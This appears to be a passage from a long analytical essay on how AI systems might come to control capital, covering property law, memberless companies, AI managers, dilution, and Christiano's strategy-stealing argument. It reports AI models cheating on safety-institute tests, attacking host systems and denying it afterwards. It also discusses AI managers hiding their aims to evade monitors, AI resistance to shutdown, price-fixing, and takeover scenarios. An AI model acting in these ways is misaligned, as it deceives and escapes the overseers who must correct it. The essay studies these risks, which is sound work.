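Legal ownership and actual control differ most when capital is held in a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has the wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend the coins. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, without a bank. If an AI agent earns $50,000 in coins and only the agent has the key, the coins probably belong in law to whoever owns the agent, but no court can move them. The agent could still lose control of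 the money, because the owner of the computer it runs on could search the computer's memory for the key or switch the computer off. Switching it off before finding the key might leave the coins inaccessible to everyone.

| | Fund with human clients | Company with no members | Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Clients, or trustees for them | The company | Probably the agent's owner |
| Right to the profits | Clients | The company | Probably the agent's owner |
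| Daily control | AI system | AI system | AI system |
| How people could take control back | Withdraw the money or replace the system | Get a court to dissolve the company | Find the key |

### What the law allows in late 2026

US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, so they have no rights or duties of their own. They are the property of the companies that make them, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* explains (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). An AI system cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns.

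Legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Utah has one of the broadest laws against legal personhood for AI. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities, including courts and the Legislature itself, from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, plants, land or the weather. The ban prevents them from giving an AI the legal rights and obligations of a company as well as those of an individual. A later Legislature could repeal the law, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns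 for animals' legal rights, has challenged it as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

Tennessee's law may be narrower than a ban on legal personhood, which is how AI Frontiers classifies it. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* describes the bill as excluding AI from the terms "human being," "life" and "natural person". That exclusion alone may not prevent AI from owning property, since corporations can own property and are not natural persons either.

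These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no rights. Their main purpose is to stop judges from creating such rights. They also leave daily control almost unchanged, since an AI system that cannot own a van could still decide where the van goes. As AI Frontiers notes, the enacted laws do not address whether a company can have managers that are not persons. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from holding corporate office, but a human director could still sign whatever the system recommended.

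### Companies without human members

Law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software can already get most of the benefits of owning property through a limited liability company (LLC), without any new rights. An LLC is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court, and its founders have great freedom to write its internal rules in an operating agreement.

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern observes that an LLC's operating agreement can give legal effect to the output of an algorithm. The software does not have to be intelligent. For example, the agreement might commit the company to buying a van whenever a program prints "buy". A founder could set up an LLC, write rules like this for all its decisions and then withdraw, leaving no members. The company would then own the system that runs it, as Häusermann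 explains in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a reply to Bayern from the viewpoint of Swiss law.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern rejects the objection that judges would refuse to go along with this, perhaps because they feared robots taking over or believed that the law exists to promote human rights. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he concedes that everything in law is open to dispute, but says regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set one up.

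The new state laws do not clearly prevent AI systems from running companies without members, because the legal person is the company and not the AI system. Idaho's statute, *Personhood Status*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence but expressly protects businesses that the state recognised before July 2022. It does not mention later companies that take their instructions from software. A Utah judge might decide that enforcing such a company's contracts would amount to recognising the AI system as a person, but could equally decide to treat the company like any other LLC.

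By June 2025, Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming had passed laws recognising companies governed through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, according to the online article *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*. These laws make it easier for software to govern companies, but they still assume that people hold the voting tokens. The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* finds the same limitation in the Marshall Islands, which recognised similar organisations in 2022, and in the European schemes it mentions.

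Few founders would give up a valuable company for nothing, so companies without members will probably remain rare unless people set them up to serve a cause after they themselves die. Far more capital could come under AI control through ordinary companies whose shareholders stop monitoring them.

### Whether property rights would keep AI systems peaceful

Unlike the states, Salib and Goldstein would let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that this would make people safer. A company has a strong reason to switch off or retrain a system that pursues the wrong goals, and the system has a strong reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If one side attacks by surprise, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher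 by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for some computing time, by ordering compensation if either side cheated. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, each will have earned 5,001 points after 1,667 deals, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack, and it can go on trading.

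This calculation treats a point in ten years' time as being worth as much as a point today. If each side values the next deal at only a fraction δ (delta) of the present one, then trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For traders who discount the future by 10% a year, one deal a day is worth about 11,500 points in total, but one deal a week is worth only about 1,640. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but with weekly deals no number would be enough. Their numbers are only illustrative, however, and they expect billions of deals. They also acknowledge that peace is not guaranteed even when trade pays better, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first.

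People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. In the same way, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because their work wouldn't use any of its chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that if it were short of energy instead, it would have a reason to stop trading with people and take their energy. Their case for peace is therefore weakest if premise 1 is true and human work has lost nearly all its value.

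Another objection is that property rights would give AI systems a lawful way to accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein worry mainly that a system could use its wealth to become powerful enough to attack without risk. They answer that an attack would be almost certain without rights, so for most systems rights would at worst delay it. They would also attach duties to the rights, such as not buying weapons or political influence and disclosing how the system uses its computing power. A system with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules.

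An AI system that reinvested its profits would break none of them, even if it ended up owning most of the world. Peace might not protect people's share either. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each could expect to end up with 40% of the original resources. Each side would prefer any peaceful split that gave it more than that. But if AI systems grew strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. A peaceful split that both sides preferred to war would then leave people with between 8 and 28%.

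Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest for AI systems that are misaligned and already hard to control. For systems that their owners can still correct, property rights would solve a problem that hardly exists and would let those systems start saving. Salib and Goldstein reply that extra resources would make little difference to a genuinely weak system, but a small fortune can grow a lot in fifty years. However, denying AI systems legal title does not stop them from controlling wealth through a wallet or an inattentive owner, and a government can tax wealth more easily if the system holds it openly.

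### Managers who know more than owners

Long before AI, owners had trouble controlling the people who managed their capital. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed that the shares of many large American companies had spread among so many people that no shareholder had enough votes to direct the managers. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here, the shareholder) depends on an agent (the manager) who has different interests and knows more about the business.

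Small shareholders also have little reason to monitor managers. Suppose managers waste $100 million, and an investigation that would recover it costs $50,000. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company would recover only $10,000, so paying for the investigation alone would leave them $40,000 worse off. Companies therefore rely on boards, auditors and share-based pay for managers, and dishonest managers risk lawsuits and prison.

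An AI manager could be harder to control, partly because it works so fast. Suppose a manager can divert an amount x from the company. With probability p, the owner finds out, takes the money back and imposes a penalty F. Stealing does not pay if

F > x(1 − p)/p

If a human manager makes 20 decisions a month and the board checks two of them, each decision has a 10% chance of being checked, and a penalty of just over $9,000 is enough to deter the theft of $1,000. If an AI manager makes 100,000 decisions a month and people check 200, the chance falls to 0.2%, and the penalty for the same theft has to exceed $499,000. It is also unclear what the penalty could be, since the system has no salary, savings or career. The owner could threaten to retrain it or switch it off, but this might give it a reason to hide its aims.

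Complexity lowers p further, because a person who checks a decision may not understand it well enough to see what is wrong with it. The AI manager may also write the reports that the owners use to judge its work. A human chief executive can mislead a board too, but usually needs the help of accountants and other colleagues, any of whom might object.

AI could also help the owners. If an AI auditor cut the cost of the investigation from $50,000 to $50, the shareholder with 0.01% would pay for it, and automated monitors could check all 100,000 decisions. The owners would then have to trust the auditor, which might miss the same things as the manager or share its aims. A perfectly aligned AI manager would have no motive to steal, whereas every human manager has some private interests. Whether AI makes the principal–agent problem better or worse therefore depends mainly on whether the systems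 are aligned.

### Votes without profits at Anthropic

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public deliberately separates ownership from control. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class and holders | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A: the public and the founders, among others | Yes | At most 49.9% on general matters |
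| N: mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| E: employees other than the founders | No | On a few matters only |
| F: one share, held by the seven founders' LLC | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T: held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

Anthropic's filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund. Those shares are about 5% of the company, which implies that there are about 17 billion in total and that the founders together own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged,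 they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

They will not have complete control, because the trust chooses most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the votes of their special share are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The special share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

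Berle and Means described managers who gained control because shareholders were too scattered to stop them. Anthropic's investors will know from the start that they are buying a share of profits without much influence, and the company presents this arrangement as a way to protect its public mission. Investors often accept such terms. According to Jay Ritter's data, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several share classes have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which may be because the most promising companies can demand more from investors. Investors might also give up control to a company with an AI manager if they consider it a good investment.

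Every holder of special voting power at Anthropic is a person or answers to one. But the arrangement shows that an LLC can have a majority of the votes in a very valuable company without any right to its profits. If Bayern is right about companies without members, software could control such an LLC at another company, though the rule about three remaining founders would prevent this at Anthropic.

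### Whether AI managers are easier to check and replace

Some features of AI managers should also make them easier to control than people. An owner could copy an AI system and watch how the copies handle thousands of chances to steal, which is impossible with a human chief executive. The owner can record everything the system reads and does, and replace it overnight without paying severance.

Suppose an AI system has 30,000 chances to steal money in testing and never does. The owner can be 95% confident that it would steal in fewer than one case in 10,000, by a standard rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of clean tests. Nobody could test a human manager so thoroughly. But if the system makes 100,000 decisions a day with similar chances to steal, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost ten thefts a day.

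The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same at work as in tests. This is doubtful for current systems, since Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was in a test throughout a simulated year of running a vending machine. Records of a system's past actions avoid this problem, but only if someone can interpret them.

Replacing an AI manager can work if the owner has a better candidate. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, rejected the price-fixing that Opus 5 had engaged in. But after ten years without human managers, a company may have nobody who knows how to run it, and the only alternatives may be AI systems with similar training and faults.

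Most companies would rent their AI manager instead of building it. They could read its records and cancel the contract, but the developer would keep the model's weights and could change how it behaves. A developer with thousands of client companies could influence all of them without buying any shares. Whoever controlled that developer would have power over far more capital than they owned. If the AI systems were aligned with them instead of with the clients, the capital would serve a few people's goals rather than the AI systems' own.

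## How human owners could lose their share to AI systems

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that people's share of the world's capital could shrink even if they watched every AI manager closely. He supposes that people own all the capital when advanced AI arrives, and that nobody starts a war or breaks the law. He compares these owners to the landed aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who owned most of Europe's productive capital and ran most of its governments, yet fell behind within a century or two of the Industrial Revolution. He expects people to become richer than ever while their share of the total falls towards zero.

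### Why old owners miss new wealth

Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories, mines and railways then paid much higher returns, and owners could expand them far more easily than an estate. Some people who started with a small loan and a single factory became richer than families with thousands of acres. Millidge expects something similar with computing power, AI systems and kinds of capital that nobody has thought of yet. A family whose money is in houses and car makers would have to move it soon enough to keep its share.

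Millidge doubts that anyone can own a little of everything, which would be the obvious way for human owners to keep their share. Index funds buy shares in large, established companies, while much of the growth in a changing economy comes from firms too new to be in any index. Some of those firms need hardly any outside money. If an AI agent started a business with $10,000 of computing time and paid for all its growth out of profits, investors could never buy in.

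Access to new firms already affects who gets rich. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026) uses a model to estimate that exclusive access to the gains from innovation in private firms can explain between half and two-thirds of the rise in the top 1%'s share of American wealth since 1979. The estimate supports Millidge's claim that most owners miss out on new wealth, but not the further claim that AI systems would get it, because the winners in the model are wealthy people.

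Even owners who supply the capital for a new business do not receive everything it produces. Suppose three AI agents each want to rent a data centre for a day. A day's rental is worth $100 to the first agent, $180 to the second and $260 to the third, and it costs the owner $40 to provide, including a normal return on the building. An owner who controlled every data centre and knew these figures could charge each agent the full amount and leave them nothing. If that owner had to charge everyone the same price, the most profitable price would be $180. The first agent would then go without, and the third would keep $80. If many owners competed until the price fell to $40, the agents would keep $420 between them.

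Human owners could prevent value leakage altogether only by acting as a single monopolist that knew what its capital was worth to every customer. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close, because harvests were fairly predictable, tenants were much alike, and everyone needed land. But a landlord could not tell what a cotton mill would earn on the same field, so the mill's owner kept more of the gain.

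### How fast a leak would drain human wealth

Millidge concludes that it is "essentially mathematically impossible" for the original owners to keep their hold on a fast-changing economy unless they capture all of the new value, since even a 1% loss compounds. At 1%, however, their share would shrink very slowly.

Suppose people own everything at first and the economy doubles in each round. AI systems keep a fraction λ (lambda) of the new wealth that human-owned capital produces, and whatever they already hold doubles as well. In each round people's wealth grows by a factor of 2 − λ and total wealth by a factor of 2, so the human share changes by a factor of

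(2 − λ) / 2

| Leak λ | Human share after ten doublings | Human wealth compared with the start | Doublings until people hold half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times | 138 |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times | 14 |
| 25% | 26% | 269 times | 5 |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times | 2.4 |

With a 1% leak, people would lose half of all wealth only after total wealth had doubled 138 times, which may be physically impossible. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If energy use rose in step with wealth, the economy would need the Sun's entire output after 44 doublings, and people would still hold 80% of the wealth at that point.

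A 50% leak would leave people owning only a small share after ten doublings. Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of new value today, which would put λ above 50% if AI systems took the place of today's newcomers. In this model, faster growth does not increase the share people lose in each doubling, but it makes the doublings come sooner. Ten doublings take about 234 years at 3% annual growth and 26 years at 30%.

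A small leak becomes much more dangerous if AI systems also save more than people do, because it only has to supply their first savings, which then grow faster than human wealth. In the earlier example of unequal saving, capital earned 20% a year, AI systems reinvested all their income and people spent half of theirs. If the AI systems in that example started with no wealth and kept 1% of the income from human-owned capital, they would hold half of all wealth after about 44 years.

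Wealth can also flow back to people. AI systems might pay taxes, lose customers to human-owned rivals, or go bankrupt and sell their machines to people cheaply. If people lose a fraction ℓ of their share in each round and regain a fraction τ (tau) of the AI systems' share, the human share settles where the two flows are equal, at

τ / (τ + ℓ)

A 1% leak in an economy that doubles each round corresponds to an ℓ of 0.5%. If people regain 2% of the AI systems' share each round (τ = 2%), their own share never falls below 80%. Any steady return flow keeps the human share above zero, so Millidge is wrong that only perfect capture would be enough. With a 50% leak, however, ℓ is 25%, and the same τ would leave people with about 7%. To keep 80%, they would have to take back everything the AI systems held in every round.

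### What dilution did to shareholders

Stock market records give some idea of how quickly newcomers dilute existing owners. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, compared dividends with economic growth in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. American dividends per share grew by 0.6% a year after inflation, while the economy grew by 3.3%. Across all 16 countries, dividend growth trailed economic growth by an average of 3.3 percentage points a year, mainly because new companies appeared and old ones issued more shares. For every American share that existed in 1926, there were about five and a half by the end of 2001.

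An American family that held the same shares for the whole century and spent every dividend would have seen its dividend income shrink by about 93% relative to the economy. But American shares returned 6.7% a year after inflation, including dividends, so a family that reinvested every dividend would have seen its fortune grow about 25-fold relative to the economy, before taxes and fees. This history seems to strongly support Millidge for owners who lived off their capital, since their dilution was severe, but owners who kept buying shares could more than make up for it.

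Owners as a group could not repeat this forever, because their wealth cannot keep outgrowing the economy they own. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that rapid technological change could also make dilution worse, because it makes existing equipment worthless almost as surely as bombs do. In the nine countries that war had badly damaged, dividend growth trailed economic growth by 4.1 percentage points a year, compared with 2.3 points in the other seven, because companies had to sell new shares to pay for rebuilding. Yet even in the war-damaged countries, shares with dividends reinvested returned an average of 4.0% a year, while the economies grew by 2.7%.

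### What happened to the aristocracies

Commenters on Millidge's essay disputed the comparison with aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived and leaves out the French royals, the Qing dynasty and many minor landowners. Economic historians have since measured what became of some of this wealth, and the results differ by country.

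Sweden fits Millidge's account best. In *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society*, Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2019) used Swedish court inventories of dead people's property. Nobles, who were less than 0.5% of the population, held 29% of private wealth in 1750 and 5% by 1900. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017), the bourgeoisie held 57% by 1900, and 40% of the nobles in the sample were poorer than the average Swede, up from 14% in 1750.

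The average noble was still 19 times as rich as the average Swede in 1900, down from 60 times in 1750. Together with the fall in the nobility's share of wealth from 29% to 5%, these figures imply that its share of the population dropped by almost half. So nobles lost part of their share of wealth because the rest of the population grew faster. People could lose part of their share to AI systems in the same way, since software can multiply much faster than any human population.

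Other Swedish evidence fits Millidge's argument less well. Between 1750 and 1900, counts and barons increased rural property from 37% to 69% of their wealth. Untitled nobles moved out of land and into loans, shares and other investments, which grew from 23% to 53% of their wealth. Over the same period, the counts and barons, who kept to the old form of capital, went from being about three times as rich as the untitled nobles to about five times as rich, helped by land prices that rose much faster than other prices. However, the untitled nobles may have had little choice if they had already lost their estates.

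Bengtsson and colleagues recount that land fell from 60% of Belgium's national wealth in 1846 to 20% in 1913, the kind of change Millidge describes. Belgian nobles' share of the wealth shrank, but they stayed in the economic elite because their land became more valuable as cities grew.

British peers kept up with other rich people for longer than the comparison suggests. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses the probate records of 3,074 hereditary peers, which give the value of what each left at death. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the decades around 1900, but peers' wealth did not fall with it, probably because many had already bought other assets. Their decline began after the First World War, around the time the government doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40%. From then on their wealth roughly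 followed that of the richest 1%, whose share of British wealth fell from about 70% in the late nineteenth century to under 20% in the early 1980s. Much of the peers' decline therefore came from politics and taxes that hit all large fortunes, and AI systems that wanted to keep their wealth would have to guard against these too.

The British figures probably make the old families look more resilient than they were. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that the government had given titles to businessmen who were much richer than the landed peers, which hid some of the decline in the old families' wealth between the wars. But the records leave out wealth in family trusts, so part of the later fall may reflect tax avoidance rather than lost wealth.

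Probate records that begin in 1858 also miss the first century of industrialisation. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, argue that landowners were already falling behind industrialists in that period because they spent too much. Many borrowed against their estates to pay for their way of life, and one observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. The new industrialists lived modestly and reinvested their profits in their firms. Rents per acre roughly tripled between 1790 and 1878, but the aristocracy's wealth still grew more slowly than the industrialists' did.

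Landowners had many chances to take part in industrialization. Mines, canals and railways all needed land, and Doepke and Zilibotti point out that many successful industrialists had no more industrial experience than landowners. If their account is right, aristocrats fell behind mainly because they did not reinvest, and much less because they could not judge a mill's value. Human owners in an AI economy could avoid that mistake by reinvesting.

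The industrialists' heirs later took up the leisurely habits of the landed families, so the industrial firms grew more slowly and the landed families could catch up a little. Human owners would have no such opportunity if the AI systems' aims stayed the same.

### Whether AI systems would keep anything for themselves

Industrialists overtook landowners because they owned their mills and kept the profits, even though steam engines did far more of the work. If AI systems, like those engines, continue to keep none of the profits, the data-centre agents' $420 goes to the people who own the agents, and all the wealth stays with humans. It may still pass from one person to another, as it did in the nineteenth century, and perhaps end up with very few people.

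Millidge accepts much of this. He writes that companies have little direct economic reason to build AI agents that act independently of human wishes, because agents that do what people want are more useful. Few customers would pay for a bookkeeping system that kept part of the money it saved them. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, from hostile people who create them deliberately, and from companies that give their systems a little more autonomy every year.

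This makes a 50% leak much less likely, at least at first. The guess that established owners capture less than half of new value is about some people gaining at the expense of others. If independent AI systems ran only 2% of human-owned capital and kept half of the new wealth it produced, the leak would be 1%, and people would still have 95% of all wealth after ten doublings. The leak would grow if independent systems ran more of the capital, perhaps because they earned higher returns and human investors sought them out.

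To prevent this, Millidge wants to keep AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without people. He would still allow agents that carry out limited tasks, such as organising an event. He thinks some systems will probably escape human control eventually anyway, and hopes to delay this until people can merge with their machines and keep up.

One commenter objected that companies will want agents that can work towards a goal for months, just as they prefer employees who can. That seems right, and AI systems have already run shops for longer than that. But an agent can pursue its owner's goal for a year without having any goal of its own. The owner loses wealth to the agent only if it diverts some, so the size of the loss depends on whether training for long tasks also produces systems with aims that nobody gave them. Reliable alignment would prevent this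 kind of loss, as another commenter noted.

People might also lose wealth by agreeing to bad deals. A third commenter pointed out that people sometimes accept deals they would normally consider unfair, and that others can persuade them to want new things. An AI system that was good at negotiating could therefore end up with more than the data-centre example suggests. Human owners could have their own AI systems negotiate for them, but they would then have to trust those systems with the whole deal.

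### Whether property rights would still protect people

All these calculations assume that human owners can still enforce their rights, which Zvi doubts. He also questions Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions that people remain the main owners of capital and can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems are far more intelligent than they are. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider whether charitable trusts could accumulate ever more capital but not whether AI systems could, since he expects AI systems to earn the best returns.

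Zvi sees a dilemma in relying on property law. AI systems will find it hard to do business if they cannot own anything, but if they can, they will end up with all the capital, even if everyone respects human property. The first claim is weaker than the second, because AI systems can do business through companies that own the assets, as long as the systems keep acting for those companies.

Property rights also depend on who can use force. Zvi endorses an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit that people's share of wealth and their ability to use or threaten violence would both fall towards zero, and that they would then lose control of the state. A gradual loss of wealth could therefore end in a sudden seizure of what people still own. At first people would have enough wealth and power to defend their property, but after enough doublings they might have to rely on AI systems to defend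 it for them.

One commenter on Millidge's essay thought that armies and police forces would have the strongest reasons to build powerful AI systems, because they face determined opponents. Their main job is to protect the existing order, which includes property rights. This would be reassuring if the systems stayed loyal and the people in charge of them respected the law. But governments have often taken property, in revolutions and land reforms, and a government that no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers would have less reason to respect their property.

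If AI systems or governments seized what people owned, people would lose their capital before Millidge's gradual process was complete. Suppose that in each doubling there is a 1% chance that someone seizes all human-owned capital. The chance of a seizure within ten doublings is almost 10%, so the expected loss is about twice what people would lose to a 1% leak over the same period. But with a 50% leak, people would have only 6% of all wealth left to seize after ten doublings.

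## Whether aligned AI would let people keep their share

Value leakage depends on premise 5, that AI systems use capital for ends people did not choose. Suppose instead that developers mostly solve alignment. People own 99% of the world's capital and have AI systems that manage it faithfully, while equally capable unaligned systems hold the other 1%. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, argued that people could then expect to keep roughly 99%, though he listed eleven ways the argument might fail.

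### The argument from symmetry

Christiano took the core of the argument from Jessica Taylor. The human owners can be divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's capital, the same as the unaligned AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, none of the 100 players has an advantage, so each can expect the same final share. The shares must total 100%, so each player can expect 1%, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

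That figure is an average over possible outcomes. If one player ended up owning everything, there would be a 1% chance that it was the AI and a 99% chance that it was a human group. The remaining 98 or 99 human groups would have nothing.

The groups can match the AI only if they can use every strategy it can. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any way an unaligned AI could gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could gain similar influence in an analogous way. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the distant future. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and doesn't involve spying on the AI. For example, an aligned system can search for good investments just as an unaligned one would, but give the profits to its owner.

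The assumption is most plausible for ordinary business. If an unaligned AI can earn 20% a year by building data centres, an aligned one should be able to do the same. Some strategies even favour the larger side. For example, unaligned systems might offer one another better terms, but people could do that too and would have far more trading partners.

Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true. Twenty-three readers of the forum where he posted the essay later estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough. Eighteen chose less than 50%, and the median was 28%.

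It is also doubtful that people would start with 99% of the world's capital and alignment solved. Shah, commenting on Christiano's essay, was unsure how that situation would come about, because he mostly worries that developers will fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway. If one popular model with a hidden flaw managed 60% of the world's capital, the unaligned share would start at 60%, and by the same symmetry people would keep 40%.

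### What alignment might cost

Christiano considers unsolved alignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If every very capable AI system wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Alignment might also work but make AI less profitable. Owners might have to pay for extra tests and monitors, or reject lucrative plans that nobody can check. Suppose aligned systems earn 19% a year and unaligned ones 20%, and both reinvest everything. By the formula for shares of wealth given earlier, an unaligned holding of 1% reaches half of all wealth after

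t = ln 99 / ln(1.20 / 1.19) ≈ 550 years

| Return on aligned capital | Return on unaligned capital | Years until a 1% holding reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 20% | 549 |
| 18% | 20% | 273 |
| 15% | 20% | 108 |
| 10% | 20% | 53 |
| 95% | 100% | 182 |

Alignment reduces the return by a twentieth in both the top and bottom rows, but the change takes a third as long when returns are five times higher.

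A one-time loss of growth reduces people's share much less than a recurring one. Suppose the owners of aligned systems stopped for a year to work on safety, and their capital did not grow while unaligned capital grew by 20%. People's share would fall from 99% to 98.8% and then stay there.

Nor does good behaviour always cost money, since GPT-6 Astra did best on Vending-Bench 2 without lying.

### How reliably current systems follow rules

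In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often AI models cheated on its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The models had to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions and counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules explicitly banned.

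All the frontier AI models that Britain's safety institute tested for cheating did cheat. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When asked afterwards, most models would not admit wrongdoing. They had searched the internet for solutions and attacked systems outside the test, including the ones hosting them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor used to detect cheating can miss cases.

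The three OpenAI models show no clear improvement from one release to the next, since gaps of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. But more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. According to the institute, quoted in The Decoder, a developer's training methods, including alignment training, strongly affect how often its models cheat.

These results are only indirect evidence for premise 5. A model that cheats to find a flag is still pursuing the goal it was given and has not saved up resources for any aim of its own. An AI manager that cheated to meet a profit target might fake its accounts, which could ruin the owner without making the AI richer. For AI systems to accumulate wealth at people's expense, they would need aims that last from one task to the next.

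### Spending on other things

People with perfectly aligned AI would still want things other than influence over the distant future, such as good food and long holidays. Christiano supposes that an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources uses all of them to gain long-run influence, while people use only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of long-run influence is then

1 / (1 + 0.1 × 99) ≈ 9%

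instead of 1%. If people used only a hundredth of their resources in this way, the AI would have just over half.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. That is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns, because their fund then grows as fast as the AI's capital and stays about ten times as large. If they keep spending part of the earnings, their share shrinks every year, as in the earlier example of unequal saving. To keep 91%, owners could never spend any of the fund or its earnings, a restraint few families have managed.

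### Threats, risks and persuasion

People's need to stay alive also makes them vulnerable to threats. An AI system that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and an aligned system could not threaten it with a plague in return. Christiano notes that machines might be vulnerable too, since they depend on complex infrastructure that people could attack.

Simply supporting people would be a smaller problem in a fast-growing economy. If food, housing and protection for everyone took 10% of world output at first and their total cost stayed the same, they would take only 1.6% after ten years of 20% annual growth.

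A small group could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The other 99% could not credibly make the same threat if they cared about the world. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is.

Some owners might take risks that others refuse. Suppose a dangerous technology raises an owner's return from 20% to 21% a year but has a 1% chance each year of destroying civilisation. Over 50 years, the chance of destruction is about 40%. If civilisation survives, the reckless owner ends up with 51% more than a cautious one who started with the same amount. An AI that did not mind the risk would accept this, and people who wanted to survive could not sensibly copy it. Christiano thinks recklessness matters less than deliberate attacks, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, but he warns that technology could change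 this.

Even if an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival could gain control of the owner's capital by persuading the owner to want something different. Owners could protect themselves by avoiding almost all unsupervised contact with other people, but hardly anyone would want to live like that. In a reply to Dai, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

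AI systems may also cooperate more easily than people. Two systems with precisely stated goals can agree on a fixed compromise and pursue it jointly, which is harder for people who are still working out what they want. If larger organisations are more efficient, a single coalition of AI systems could outperform 99 separate human groups.

Christiano suggests that people could pool their capital and vote on how to use it, or hold a lottery for control. If 99 owners with $1 billion each drew lots, each would have a 1-in-99 chance of controlling $99 billion. On average they would lose nothing, and they would gain the efficiency of a large organisation. The lottery would keep the capital under human control, but that control would belong to one person.

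### Systems that defer to their owners' mistakes

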